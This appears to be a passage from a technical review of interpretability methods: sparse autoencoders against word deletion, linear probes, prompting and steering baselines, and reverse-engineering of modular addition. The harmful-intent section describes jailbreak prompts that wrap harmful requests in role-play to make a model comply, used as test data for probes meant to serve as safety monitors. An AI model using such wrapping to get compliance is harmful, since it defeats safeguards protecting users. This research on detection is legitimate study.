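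The match depends on the layer. At layer 4, which Marks and colleagues had used, word deletion reached only 86.5%, less than SHIFT without retraining, possibly because later layers infer gender from clues that the deletion missed, such as first names. The rules restrict data, so researchers testing a rival method may use another layer, but they should choose it without looking at scores on the balanced set. If the author chose layer 1 because it scored best on that set, the comparison somewhat favored word deletion. Marks still accepts that a method with the same data and access can match SHIFT on this task.

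Word deletion also predated SHIFT. De-Arteaga and colleagues had tried it five years earlier, in the paper that introduced the biographies. Deleting first names, pronouns and titles reduced the differences between the classifier's results for men and women and left overall accuracy roughly unchanged. But a neural network could still guess gender correctly from the edited biographies 68.2% of the time (chance was 50%), using words like "husband" and "mother".

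Word deletion worked even though a researcher might have expected it to fail when gender predicts every label. This is probably because nurses' and professors' biographies differ so much in other ways that a classifier can tell them apart with little reliance on faint traces of gender. The concept bottleneck was a sensible baseline, but SHIFT's apparent advantage depended on nobody having tried word deletion, which was a better one. This is why the comparison with the best existing baseline matters most.

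### "Fancy token deletion"

The result made Marks worry that SHIFT might be only "fancy token deletion", much as saliency maps had turned out to resemble fancy edge detection. The post contains some evidence for this. A language model first replaces each token with a fixed list of numbers, its embedding, before using any context. A feature at this stage can depend only on which token is present, so holding a "she" feature at zero is close to deleting the word "she".

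Ten of the 55 ablated features were embedding features. Removing only those ten helped more than removing only the other 45, especially for the worst group. It gave 85.6% accuracy on profession and 72.3% on the worst group, compared with 84% and 58.5% for the other 45.

Still, removing the 45 later features raised accuracy well above the original 61.9%, so SHIFT doesn't work through embeddings alone. This would be stronger evidence if those features represented gender in some general way. But Marks and colleagues observe that many of the features the classifier relied on simply detect gendered pronouns or names, and such a feature isn't more general just because it is in a later layer. Marks regards the results without embedding features, on Pythia and on the larger Gemma-2-2B, as "very weak evidence" that SHIFT would work more generally.

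Unlike word deletion, SHIFT can reveal a cue nobody had noticed. The experiment didn't really test this, because the researchers had chosen gender as the cue. Anyone who read a few dozen of the labelled biographies would also have noticed that all the professors were men. A better test would give the 67 features to people who did not know what was wrong with the data.

### A task that would separate them

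To distinguish SHIFT from word deletion, researchers need a spurious cue that deleting words can't remove. Suppose that in a set of graded essays, every correct essay also has a confident tone, so a classifier learns to reward confidence. Deleting "certainly" and "clearly" would leave most of the tone intact. If SHIFT fixed this classifier and word deletion did not, SHIFT would be doing more than deleting words.

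Later work has partly moved in this direction. *SAEBench* (2025), a set of tests for sparse autoencoders, includes an automated version of SHIFT and applies it to Amazon reviews as well as biographies. The review task is to separate a customer's opinion from the product type. Product type is harder to delete than gender because almost any noun in a camera review may reveal it. Marks suggested this task as a possible test for comparing SHIFT with word deletion.

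The benchmark measures how much of the gap between the biased classifier and the oracle an ablation closes:

score = (accuracy after ablation − original accuracy) / (oracle accuracy − original accuracy)

With the figures from the original experiment, SHIFT without retraining would score (88.5 − 61.9) / (93.0 − 61.9) = 0.86. However, the automated version chooses features with a probe trained to predict the spurious cue, so it needs gender labels, which the original experiment did not allow. The automated version is a reasonable way to compare autoencoders, but a high score does not show that word deletion would have done worse than SHIFT.

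The automated tests also give some reason to doubt how much human understanding contributes. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (2024) replaces the human judge of features with a language model. Scores before and after this filter had a correlation of 0.81, and the language model judged most of the features selected with the help of the labels to be interpretable. If the labels already pick out the right features, a judge has less to do. The judge mattered more in the original task, which had no such labels.

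Another successor is concept ablation fine-tuning, which Casademunt and colleagues introduced in 2025. As *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) describes it, researchers compare a model's activations before and after fine-tuning, find the main directions in which they differ, and interpret these directions to identify the unwanted ones. They then fine-tune the model while removing those directions from its activations. For example, if the activations are (2, 1) and the unwanted direction is (0.6, 0.8), the overlap is 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2. Subtracting 2 × (0.6, 0.8) leaves (0.8, −0.6), which has no overlap with the unwanted direction. Unlike in SHIFT, the ablation stops when training ends, so nothing is removed from the finished model's activations.

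This approach could apply to traits that don't correspond to particular words, where deleting words would help little. It is therefore broader than SHIFT, but success on such a trait would not show that SHIFT itself does more than delete words. Marks thought the Amazon reviews might suit a direct comparison and guessed that the tasks in the other follow-up papers would not.

Some tasks may also defeat both methods. Marks gives the example of a classifier that should judge whether statements are true but has learned to judge whether smart humans would believe them. Word deletion cannot work here because no list of words separates the two. Marks expects SHIFT to fail as well, when a person judges the features. A feature for "true" and a feature for "true according to smart humans" would be active on nearly the same passages, so the person would have little basis for choosing between them. The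 word-deletion post similarly recommends that researchers move on from gender and profession to pairs such as doing what a person wants and doing what merely looks good to them.

### If new data were allowed

If any method were allowed, a competitor could collect or write biographies of male nurses and female professors. The oracle indicates how well this would work. Its profession accuracy is 93.0%, practically the same as SHIFT's 93.1%, and it scores about three points higher on the worst group. It also needs neither autoencoders throughout the model nor a person to inspect 67 features. Marks has no doubt that SHIFT would not beat this approach.

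SHIFT could still have failed by its own standard, because gender predicted every label perfectly during retraining. If the ablation had left a strong trace of gender in the activations, the classifier could have learned to use it again. Instead, gender accuracy fell slightly, from 54.0% to 52.0%. The researchers had used their descriptions of 55 features to predict what removing the features would do, and they were largely right, though many of the features did little more than detect a pronoun or a name.

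## Sparse autoencoders against linear probes and prompts

SHIFT applied sparse autoencoders to one task with one spurious cue, which is too little evidence to judge them by. In 2025 several groups compared sparse autoencoders with simple methods on hundreds of datasets and concepts. Most comparisons tested how well each method detected a concept in a text or steered a model towards one, and the simple methods usually did better. Researchers still disagree about whether these results count against sparse autoencoders, interpretability in general or the choice of tasks.

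### Detecting a concept

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) collected 113 datasets, each pairing texts with answers to a yes-or-no question, such as whether a headline ran on the front page, whether an athlete plays basketball or whether one sentence follows logically from another. They ran the texts through Google's open model Gemma-2-9B and trained probes on its activations at the last token. They repeated the core experiments on Meta's Llama-3.1-8B.

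An ordinary probe reads the activations directly. For an autoencoder probe, the researchers first converted the activations into features and compared each feature's average activity on the "yes" texts with its average on the "no" texts. They kept the 16 or 128 features with the largest differences and trained a linear classifier on those. If each feature stands for one concept, a classifier that sees only a few relevant features should have less opportunity to learn accidents of the training data. This advantage should matter most when the data are poor, so the researchers made them poor in four ways:

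- **Scarce data.** They trained on as few as 2 examples and at most 1,024.
- **Imbalanced data.** The share of "yes" examples ranged from 5% to 95%.
- **Noisy labels.** They flipped up to half of the training labels.
- **Shifted data.** On eight datasets, they tested the probes on texts unlike the training texts, for instance translations, or cartoon characters in place of historical figures.

They scored probes by AUC, the chance that a probe ranks a random "yes" example above a random "no" example. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1.

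### Counting wins and measuring gains

The baselines were five standard methods, among them logistic regression (the usual linear probe), nearest neighbours and a small neural network. An obvious way to compare them with autoencoder probes is to count the datasets on which each method scores highest. Kantamneni and colleagues instead imagined a practitioner who already has the five baselines, and asked how much this person would gain from autoencoder probes as well. They call the test the "Quiver of Arrows":

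1. For each dataset, choose the baseline with the best AUC on validation data, which are examples kept out of training.
2. Record the AUC of the chosen method on separate test data.
3. Repeat both steps with autoencoder probes among the options.
4. Compare the average test AUC with and without the autoencoder probes.

An invented example shows why it is better to choose between methods on validation data than to count wins on test data. Suppose an autoencoder probe and a baseline are equally good, and on each dataset each is equally likely to score 0.89 or 0.91 on the test data, independently of the other. The autoencoder probe will be ahead on a quarter of the datasets. A researcher who always takes the better test score will report an average of 0.905, since at least one method scores 0.91 three-quarters of the time. The gain of 0.005 over the baseline's average of 0.90 comes from seeing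 the test results before choosing, which a practitioner can't do. If the practitioner chooses on validation data, where the luck is independent of the luck on the test data, the average stays at 0.90.

The test can also show the value of a method that seldom wins. Suppose an autoencoder probe loses slightly on 90 of 100 datasets but scores 0.95 on the other ten, where the best baseline scores 0.75. Counting wins would put the baselines ahead by 90 to 10. But a gap of 0.20 would show up in the validation data, so a practitioner would use the autoencoder probe on those ten datasets and raise the average score across all 100 by 0.02.

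Sparse autoencoders failed this test. With plentiful, balanced data, the practitioner would have chosen an autoencoder probe on 14 of the 113 datasets, and average performance would have fallen slightly. With scarce or imbalanced data, the practitioner would have chosen one on up to 40 datasets, again with no average gain. The rule doesn't work for noisy labels or shifted data, because the validation data no longer resemble the test data. For those settings, the researchers compared logistic regression directly with a single autoencoder probe. The autoencoder probe had no meaningful advantage with noisy labels and often did worse on shifted data.

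One of the failures on shifted data occurred because a feature did not respond to French. The task was to tell whether a text contains the phrase "living room", and the feature's AUC was 0.99 in English but 0.64 on French translations. When the researchers translated the phrase into 15 languages, they found that the feature was most active on the English version and not active at all on the French one. Its automatic description was "mentions of living rooms", with no indication that French was excluded.

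The number of wins also depends on the baseline. Researchers at Anthropic had earlier reported a slight advantage for autoencoder probes on one dataset. Their probes used each feature's highest activity anywhere in the text, so they could pick up information spread over many tokens. When Kantamneni and colleagues tried this on 60 datasets, the share on which the autoencoder probe won rose from 2.2% to 19.6%, but the baseline still used only the last token. They then added a linear probe that learns how much weight to give each token, and allowed both methods to use either the last token or the whole text. The autoencoder probes' share fell to 8.7%.

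*Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* reports that the researchers wanted sparse autoencoders to win and repeatedly found promising results, which disappeared once they had looked hard for a strong baseline. They also tested eight autoencoder designs published between 2023 and 2024. The newer designs reconstruct activations better, but their slight advantage in probing was not statistically significant. This fits Korznikov and colleagues' finding that autoencoders can reconstruct artificial data well and still miss most of its true features.

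### Harmful intent in unfamiliar prompts

In March 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team published a similar comparison on an AI safety task: detecting whether a user is asking for something harmful. They made the task difficult by including misleading prompts. Some were jailbreaks, which wrap a harmful request in text designed to make the model comply, such as a role-play. Others contained an alarming request but asked only how many words it had. The team trained probes on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 from other sources, with disguises that did not appear in training.

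A plain linear probe had an AUC of 1.0 on the training and validation prompts and 0.999 on the unfamiliar ones. Probes that used a single autoencoder feature could not fit even the training set. Probes with about 20 features fit it and did nearly perfectly on new prompts of the familiar kind, but they were clearly worse on the unfamiliar prompts. The team had expected the reverse, because a probe with only a few meaningful features seemed less likely to rely on spurious cues. They suspected that the autoencoders had seen too little conversation, so they trained them further on chat data, but this closed only about half the gap.

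In another experiment, the team traced some of the loss to the autoencoder's reconstruction of the activations. A linear probe trained on the reconstruction instead of the activations performed only 0.0018 worse on familiar test prompts, but 0.048 worse on unfamiliar ones. The limit on the number of features cannot explain this drop, because the probe could use everything in the reconstruction. The autoencoder must have discarded information that mattered mainly for unfamiliar prompts.

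The rest of the gap has several possible explanations. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts in the model, especially as its definition depends on the judgement of whoever labels the prompts. The autoencoder may have missed the relevant concepts or represented them poorly. It may also have represented the spurious cues as cleanly as the real ones, in which case restricting the probe to a few features would not steer it towards the real ones. Smith and colleagues suspect a mixture of these and, in hindsight, are unsure whether even an ideal autoencoder should beat a linear probe on unfamiliar data.

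The team nevertheless decided to give less priority to basic research on sparse autoencoders, and suggested that the field had invested too much in them. They still planned to keep the technique as one tool among others. They were also surprised by how well the linear probe did and thought such probes could serve as monitors that need little compute.

### Steering a model

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested both detection and steering. It used 500 concepts for each experimental setting, taken from Neuronpedia, a website that publishes automatically written descriptions of autoencoder features. In the steering test, each method has to make a model include a concept in its answers to ordinary instructions. For example, if the concept is baseball and the instruction is to write a poem, the poem should involve baseball.

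Prompting means telling the model to include the concept. Fine-tuning uses example answers that contain the concept to change the model's weights or to train small parts added to it. LoRA, a common form of fine-tuning that takes little compute, trains only a small set of extra weights. Difference-in-means subtracts the average activations on texts without the concept from the average on texts with it, and uses the result as a steering vector. For example, if the averages in a three-neuron network are [0.8, 0, 0.35] with cats and [0.2, 0, 0.35] without, the vector is [0.6, 0, 0]. Its third entry is zero because the third neuron is equally active in both cases. The autoencoder method steers with the direction of the feature whose description is the target concept.

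A language model acting as judge gives each answer 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept, for following the instruction and for fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three:

score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

An answer with scores of 2, 2 and 1 gets 3 / (0.5 + 0.5 + 1) = 1.5. If any of the three scores is 0, the overall score is 0, so a method can't succeed by making the model repeat "baseball" endlessly or by leaving it to write a good poem about the sea.

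These are average results over two layers in each of two Gemma models:

| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA fine-tuning | not tested | 0.615 |
| Difference-in-means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

Each method's average score gives a rough idea of how often it succeeded. An answer with no zero on any of the three counts scores between 1 and 2, so an average of 0.165 means that at most 16.5% of the autoencoder-steered answers avoided a zero. At least 45% of the prompted answers did.

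The linear probe was almost the best detector in the table and the worst at steering. A direction that separates texts about baseball from other texts isn't necessarily one the model uses when it writes about baseball. Bau makes this distinction between the information a network contains and the information it uses. A commenter on the DeepMind post reported that in work from 2023, probe directions classified well but did not steer, while the difference between class averages did both.

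The comparison puts the autoencoder at a disadvantage because difference-in-means, fine-tuning and the linear probe all learned from labelled examples of each concept, while the autoencoder relied on an automatic description that might be wrong. Wu and colleagues also tried a version that used the labelled examples instead of the descriptions to pick the feature that best detected the concept. This raised the autoencoder's detection score from 0.695 to 0.917, so most of the shortfall in detection came from picking the wrong feature. It did not improve steering, where the score was 0.157.

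### A reply with different features

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) thought that better features would change the steering result. *Steering LLMs? Actually, Sparse Autoencoders can outperform simple baselines* reports steering scores close to AxBench's figure for LoRA, though still below prompting. They changed several things at once, so it takes some work to tell which change made the difference.

The main change was in how they selected and labelled features. They took posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their questions with topics like "baseball", and looked for features whose activity matched a tag. They measured the match with a version of the F1 score, which combines how many of the tagged posts a feature catches with how rarely it is active on other posts:

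F1 = 2TP / (2TP + w × FP + FN)

TP counts the tagged posts where the feature is active, FP counts the untagged posts where it is active, and FN counts the tagged posts where it is inactive. The weight w is 1 in the ordinary F1 score. With their settings, w is about 10 for a tag that appears on 1% of posts.

Suppose 100 posts out of 10,000 have the baseball tag. Feature A is active on 60 of them and on 10 other posts, while feature B is active on 90 of them and on 60 others. The ordinary score is slightly higher for B (0.72 against 0.71). The weighted score is higher for A (0.46 against 0.23) because it penalises B heavily for its 60 false alarms. The procedure thus selects features that are active on little besides the topic. It then discards rare tags, along with features that seem unlikely to affect the model's output, and keeps the 50 best pairs of feature and tag from each forum.

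They also used sparser autoencoders and tuned the steering strength separately for each feature, whereas by their account AxBench used one strength for all of them. Neither change seems to have mattered much. Sparsity made little difference when they tested it, and discarding features with little apparent effect on the output helped only modestly. When they steered with 100 random features under their Neuronpedia descriptions, the results were about as poor as AxBench's. They probably tuned the strengths the same way in that test, and if so, tuning can't explain most of the improvement. Features their procedure selected steered better than random ones even under the original Neuronpedia descriptions. So most of the improvement came from the choice of features, and simpler labels probably contributed.

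AxBench starts with a concept and tests how well a method steers towards it, whereas Jørgensen and Hansen start with the dictionary and keep the concepts for which it has an unusually good feature. That may be why labelled data improved steering in their reply but not in AxBench, where the researchers had to find a feature for every concept on the list, whether or not a good one existed. The result is good evidence that some autoencoder features cause what their labels describe, but it doesn't show whether the dictionary will contain such a feature for a particular concept.

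The comparison with LoRA is also weaker than it looks. LoRA's score comes from AxBench, and LoRA was not run on the Stack Exchange concepts. Prompting was run on them and scored clearly higher than on AxBench's concepts, possibly because a label like "baseball" is easier for a model to process than a long, automatically generated description. LoRA's score might have improved for the same reason.

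Some of their checks support the result. They tuned the procedure on one layer and seven forums, then also applied it to a second layer and four more forums. A small trial with Danish students found no clear evidence that the judge was biased, although the students were more generous with some scores. However, the judge sometimes gave a concept score of 0 to answers that plainly contained the concept.

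Jørgensen and Hansen think prompting is a somewhat unfair rival, because developers train chat models to follow instructions. That makes prompting's wins less surprising, but someone who wants to control a model would still choose the prompt. They largely agree, and describe steering with features as "controlled damage" that is less useful in production than in research. *The Eiffel Tower Llama*, a project that tried to make a Llama model preoccupied with the Eiffel Tower, reached a similar conclusion. A carefully tuned feature steered better than AxBench's results suggest, but an instruction in the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation) did better still. Steering with several Eiffel Tower features at once added little.

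Autoencoders have also beaten difference-in-means on a narrower task. In *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference in Language Model Steering*, Xie (2025) steered with a single feature linked to reasoning. Constant steering often made the model repeat one word, so Xie let the strength decay from token to token. This method beat difference-in-means on mathematical problems and matched it on a test of following instructions. But Xie compares the effect to adding a guiding token to the text, so the method should again be compared with a short prompt.

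### Finding a variable inside a model

Prompts can't serve as a baseline for every task. *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark of Mueller, Geiger and Wiegreffe (2025), includes a test of whether a method can locate a quantity that a model uses to compute an answer. Suppose a model adds 17 and 25, and a researcher thinks they have found where it represents whether to carry a 1. The researcher takes the supposed carry signal from a sum that needs no carrying, such as 11 + 22, and inserts it while the model adds 17 and 25. If the researcher has found the right place, the model should answer 32 instead of 42.

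Researchers can choose to swap activations of single neurons, autoencoder features or directions found by distributed alignment search, a method that learns from examples which directions produce the expected change. Mueller and colleagues found that distributed alignment search did best and that autoencoder features were no better than neurons.

The baseline here is raw neurons, which autoencoders are supposed to improve on, so the result is direct evidence about autoencoders. In SHIFT, by contrast, removing autoencoder features worked much better than removing neurons. Many of the features in that experiment detected particular words, and such features may be easier for an autoencoder to learn than an intermediate step in a calculation.

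Distributed alignment search now has stronger competitors. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), which reports on an open contest built on the benchmark, describes substantial improvements from methods that can learn nonlinear relationships as well as linear directions. These higher scores need some caution because a flexible method, like a flexible probe, may itself compute part of what it appears to find in the model. The proof cited by Méloux and colleagues, that matching by intervention can succeed even on random networks, concerns the same kind of test.

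### Whether interpretability had a reason to win

Marks thought the DeepMind experiments were valuable but objected to the conclusion about sparse autoencoders. Even if an autoencoder perfectly and completely split activations into concepts that people understand, he would not expect probes on a few of its features to generalise much better than ordinary probes. He thought the experiments tested whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on a few sensible concepts, an idea for which he had seen only weak arguments. He therefore thought the failure should lower people's opinion of autoencoders less than their opinion of interpretability in general on this task, where there was little reason to expect it to help.

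By his principle of choosing tasks where something blocks ordinary training, harmful intent and steering towards baseball were both poor choices. For harmful intent, anyone can write harmful and harmless prompts and train on them. He estimates that only about 35% of the expected value of interpretability comes from discovering problems that nobody anticipated. He thinks most of the rest comes from overseeing how a model reaches its answers when no data separate the good way from the bad one, as in the SHIFT experiment.

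One commenter doubted that this situation would arise often if researchers put as much effort into making data as into interpretability. The chest X-ray example partly answers this objection, but it also shows that the value of interpretability on such tasks depends on how hard it would be to get better data.

Marks says he would accept a probing experiment as fair if people used their understanding of the features to choose which ones the probe may use. Kantamneni and colleagues tried a similar experiment on three of the shifted datasets, with OpenAI's o1 model in place of a person. The model ranked the eight most useful features by relevance, based on their descriptions, and the researchers dropped the less relevant ones. This raised AUC by 0.024 and 0.052 on two datasets, far less than the probes had lost on the shifted data. On the third, they concluded that the probe needed all eight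 features. Three datasets are a small sample, and a person might have chosen better, but no description would have shown that the "living room" feature did not respond to French.

Neel Nanda, a co-author of the DeepMind post, replied that the probing experiment was only one of his reasons. Several other attempts at practical tasks had also failed, researchers kept finding faults in the features themselves, and the few successes either seemed contrived or concerned discovery. He argued that if sparse autoencoders were as good as people had hoped, useful applications should not be so hard to find. He also thought that losing to linear probes at detecting harmful intent counts against autoencoders whatever the reason, because people care about that task. He would have been content with a score slightly below the linear probe's, but the gap was large enough to make him suspect that the autoencoder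 had not found the right concept. He agreed that the team could have chosen better tasks and asked for suggestions.

Marks seems right that the poor showing of sparse probes is weak evidence about autoencoders themselves, but his objection doesn't cover all the results. The loss of information in DeepMind's reconstructions and the failure to beat raw neurons in MIB are both faults of the autoencoders. The results also look worse for the field as a whole, since the winning linear probes were not interpretability methods under Marks's definition.

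Another commenter questioned whether the benchmark measured the right concept. People labelled the prompts as harmful or harmless, and a linear probe trained on those labels will find whatever direction matches them best. The model might have a slightly different concept, which the commenter called "schmarmful". An autoencoder that found this concept would match the human labels less well than the probe, but reveal more about how the model represents the prompts. The commenter suggested testing how well each method predicts the model's behaviour instead, such as whether it will refuse a request. DeepMind's experiment can't settle this, because the team labelled harmful prompts as harmful whether or not the model refused them.

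### Looking for unknown patterns

In all these tasks, the researcher starts with a concept and uses a method to find it or act on it. *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (2025) argues that this is why autoencoders did badly. A linear probe needs labelled examples, so somebody has to know the concept already, whereas an autoencoder needs no labels and can reveal concepts that nobody thought to look for. According to the paper, the negative results concern known concepts, while most of the recent successes concern unknown ones.

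The probing studies contain some evidence for this. In an early version of DeepMind's data, one of the features that best separated harmful from harmless prompts activated on question marks. The team checked the data and found that only the harmless prompts contained questions. They corrected this and other formatting differences before the final comparison, so the autoencoder helped improve the data on which the linear probe scored 0.999.

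Kantamneni and colleagues made a similar discovery in a dataset of human and AI-written texts. A feature that was active mostly on full stops could distinguish the two with an AUC of 0.82, because the AI texts were more likely to end with one. They then ran their baseline, a linear probe, over 2.8 million tokens of general text and found it was most active on punctuation. The autoencoder is therefore not necessary for such discoveries, although the researchers already knew what to look for when they tried the probe. According to Marks, a probe used this way is arguably an interpretability technique, so its success counts mainly against autoencoders.

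They also found errors in CoLA, a well-known collection of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical. One feature often disagreed with the labels, and many of the disputed sentences did look ungrammatical. In a sample of 1,000 sentences, a majority vote of three large language models judged 25% of the labels wrong. The linear probe also helped identify the mislabelled sentences, but the single feature was considerably more accurate on them. A probe trained on wrong labels tends to learn some of the errors, while a single feature has little capacity to do so. Overall, though, the two were about equally accurate on the corrected labels, so the feature must have done worse on the sentences whose original labels were right. It would be more useful for finding suspicious labels than for replacing the probe.

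*Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) turns this use into a general method for analysing text. A "reader" model processes each document, and an autoencoder converts its activations into a list of how active each feature is. A researcher can then compare two collections of documents by counting how often each feature is active in them. If a feature for apologies is active in 30% of one chatbot's answers and 5% of another's, the researcher can find the difference without having thought to look for apologies. The paper reports that this method finds larger differences than a frontier language model, at between a half and an eighth of the cost, and that it finds unexpected correlations within a dataset more reliably.

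The case for autoencoders is probably stronger for finding correlations within one collection than for comparing two. When a researcher compares two collections, every document is already labelled by the collection it came from, so a linear probe can learn to separate them. The researcher can then see what the probe responds to, as Kantamneni and colleagues did with the full stops. A search for correlations within one collection has no such labels. With 10,000 features there are about 50 million pairs, far too many to check one by one with a language model, but their correlations are easy to calculate from feature activities. As with the dead salmon, a search of this size will produce accidental matches, about 2.5 million at a rate of 5%, so any surprising pair needs testing on documents that weren't used to find it.

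Developers are also building autoencoders into tools for everyday analysis. *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini, 2026) presents SAEfarer, a program for examining text classifiers. With a news classifier, for example, an analyst can open a feature that is active on sports statistics, read the passages that activate it, test it on new text, and see which categories the model confuses when the feature is active. A natural baseline would be an analyst who spends the same time reading misclassified articles.

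## Reverse-engineering modular addition: what a small model can show

Sparse autoencoders are hard to grade partly because nobody knows what a large model's true features are. Some researchers therefore study networks small enough to explain from input to output. The standard example is modular addition. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) explains how one small network does it, and the evidence for the explanation is unusually strong. Later researchers found what looked like a different algorithm in similar networks, and they still disagree about how different it is.

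### Addition on a circle

Modular addition works like arithmetic on a clock. Three hours after ten o'clock is one o'clock, because 10 + 3 = 13, and 13 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 12. Nanda and colleagues used 113 numbers instead of 12. They trained a one-layer transformer (a small version of the architecture behind most language models) on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums and tested it on the rest. The network soon memorised the training sums but failed on the others. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, it began to get nearly all of the others right. Researchers call this delayed jump in accuracy "grokking", and Nanda and colleagues wanted to explain it.

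According to Nanda and colleagues, the finished network works like this:

1. It places each number on a circle and stores the cosine and sine of its angle. On a 12-hour clock, 10 would be at 300° and 3 at 90°.
2. It combines the angles A and B of the two inputs with two identities from trigonometry: cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B, and sin(A + B) = sin A cos B + cos A sin B.
3. It gives each possible answer, at angle C, the score cos(A + B − C), which is 1 for the right answer and lower for the others.
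4. It does this on several circles at once, with different spacing between the numbers, and adds up the scores.

For 10 + 3, the cosines are 0.5 and 0, and the sines are −0.87 and 1. The identities give a cosine of 0.87 and a sine of 0.5, which belong to an angle of 30°, or one o'clock. The answer 1 therefore scores 1, but the answer 2 scores 0.87, which is uncomfortably close. A second circle, with 150° between one hour and the next, separates them:

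| Answer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score at 30° per hour | 1 | 0.87 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.87 | −1 |
| Score at 150° per hour | 1 | −0.87 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | 0.87 | −1 |
| Total | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | −2 |

(The answers 8 to 12 repeat the scores of 6 to 2.) Each row of scores is a wave, and the right answer is the only one where both waves peak. The network with 113 numbers used five waves, with frequencies of 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. A wave's frequency is the number of times it goes round the circle as the input runs through all 113 numbers. At frequency 14, an answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998, almost as much as the right one, but at frequency 35 it scores −0.990.

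### Why the explanation is convincing for that network

Nanda and colleagues give four kinds of evidence:

- The network's internal values rise and fall in regular waves. Its representations of the input numbers use only 6 of the 56 possible frequencies, and the later parts use 5 of those 6.
- The intermediate results are where the algorithm predicts. The weights between the neurons and the outputs consist almost entirely of ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each frequency. Along these directions, the neurons' activations match cos(A + B) and sin(A + B), with 93–98% of the variation explained.
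- Most single neurons follow a simple formula. For 433 of the 512 neurons, a formula with one frequency explains more than 85% of the variation.
- Ablations have the predicted effects. Removing any of the five frequencies from the outputs clearly increased the loss (the measure of error that training minimises). Removing everything except the five reduced it by 70%.

The ablations show that the network's outputs depend on the waves, which could otherwise have been a by-product, like the information about age in the loan model. As a control, the researchers also removed the other frequencies, and this did no harm. The formulas are also unlikely to fit by chance. Five waves, with one adjustable coefficient each, account for 95% of the variation in the network's roughly 1.4 million scores, one for every answer to every sum. When the researchers replaced each of the 433 neurons with its formula,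 the loss rose by only 3% and accuracy did not change.

The researchers also used the explanation to track changes during training that test accuracy did not show. They measured how well the network did with only the five frequencies and how badly it did without them, and found that the algorithm formed between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes, while performance on new sums was still poor. Performance jumped afterwards, as the network lost its memorised answers. This finding helps explain grokking, although it did not let the researchers predict when the jump would come.

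### The Pizza

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) called this algorithm the Clock in *The Clock and the Pizza*. It must multiply values from the two inputs, which a transformer can do with attention, the mechanism that moves information between positions in the input. They trained transformers to add modulo 59 and held attention constant in some of them. The networks with constant attention also learned to add perfectly, but their scores did not fit the Clock.

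Zhong and colleagues concluded that these networks average the two positions on the circle instead. The midpoint falls inside the circle, and its direction shows which "pizza slice", and so which answer, it belongs to. The score for each answer becomes

score = |cos((A − B)/2)| × cos(A + B − C)

The first factor depends on how far apart the inputs are, and the second is the Clock's score. On a 12-hour clock, the first factor is 0.97 for 6 + 7 but 0.26 for 10 + 3, although both sums come to 1. It is zero for 10 + 4, because the two numbers are opposite each other and their midpoint is the centre of the circle. The midpoint of 9 and 3 is also the centre, so the network cannot distinguish 10 + 4 from 9 + 3 using this circle alone. It needs other circles, on which the same pairs are closer together. When only one circle was kept, one such network got 32.8% of sums right.

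For each of this network's three main circles, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in the scores and the Clock formula about 75%. If nobody had thought of the Pizza formula, 75% might have seemed a fairly good fit. A good fit is therefore much stronger evidence when the researchers have also tried a rival formula.

Which of the two algorithms a network learned depended on its width and on how much of its attention the researchers left in place, with a fairly sharp boundary between the algorithms. Many networks learned neither. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers arranged the numbers in circles, and only 6–12% of those with two to four layers did. The threshold for counting as circular was strict, so some of the other networks may have come close. But others arranged the numbers along a line or a three-dimensional curve, and Zhong and colleagues left the analysis of these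 networks to future work.

### One algorithm or two

Two papers by largely the same team argue that the Clock and the Pizza have more in common than this suggests. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) describes a shared template. A neuron tuned to one frequency is active for a cluster of possible answers that includes the right one. Neurons at other frequencies have different clusters, and only the right answer belongs to all of them. This resembles the way the Chinese Remainder Theorem identifies a number from its remainders. For example, the only whole number below 91 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13 is 10. Different circuits can fit the template, so it is compatible with the differences that Zhong and colleagues found.

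Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, go further and claim that the circuits are the same. In a true Clock, the values that reach the neurons should lie on the rim of a circle, whereas in a Pizza they should fill a disc. The team examined one network of each type that Zhong and colleagues had published and found a disc in both. They conclude that the Clock is possible in theory but does not arise naturally. A design that places the two inputs side by side instead of adding them produced a four-dimensional shape, which they regard as a more general version of the disc.

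If they are right, the original explanation was wrong about how the network combines the two inputs but right about the circles, the few frequencies and the final scores. The two types of network still differ in their outputs, since in the Pizza the score of the right answer depends much more on the distance between the inputs. Whether they count as two algorithms depends partly on how much detail the word "algorithm" covers.

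A similar dispute arose over other tasks. The numbers used in modular addition form a group, which is a set with a rule for combining any two members that meets certain conditions. The ways to reorder five cards form another group, where combining two reorderings means doing one after the other. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) claimed that networks use a generalised form of the Clock for all such tasks, with matrices in place of angles. *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023) examined networks trained on reorderings of five and six objects and concluded that they instead sort the reorderings into families called cosets, such as all those that put the ace on top.

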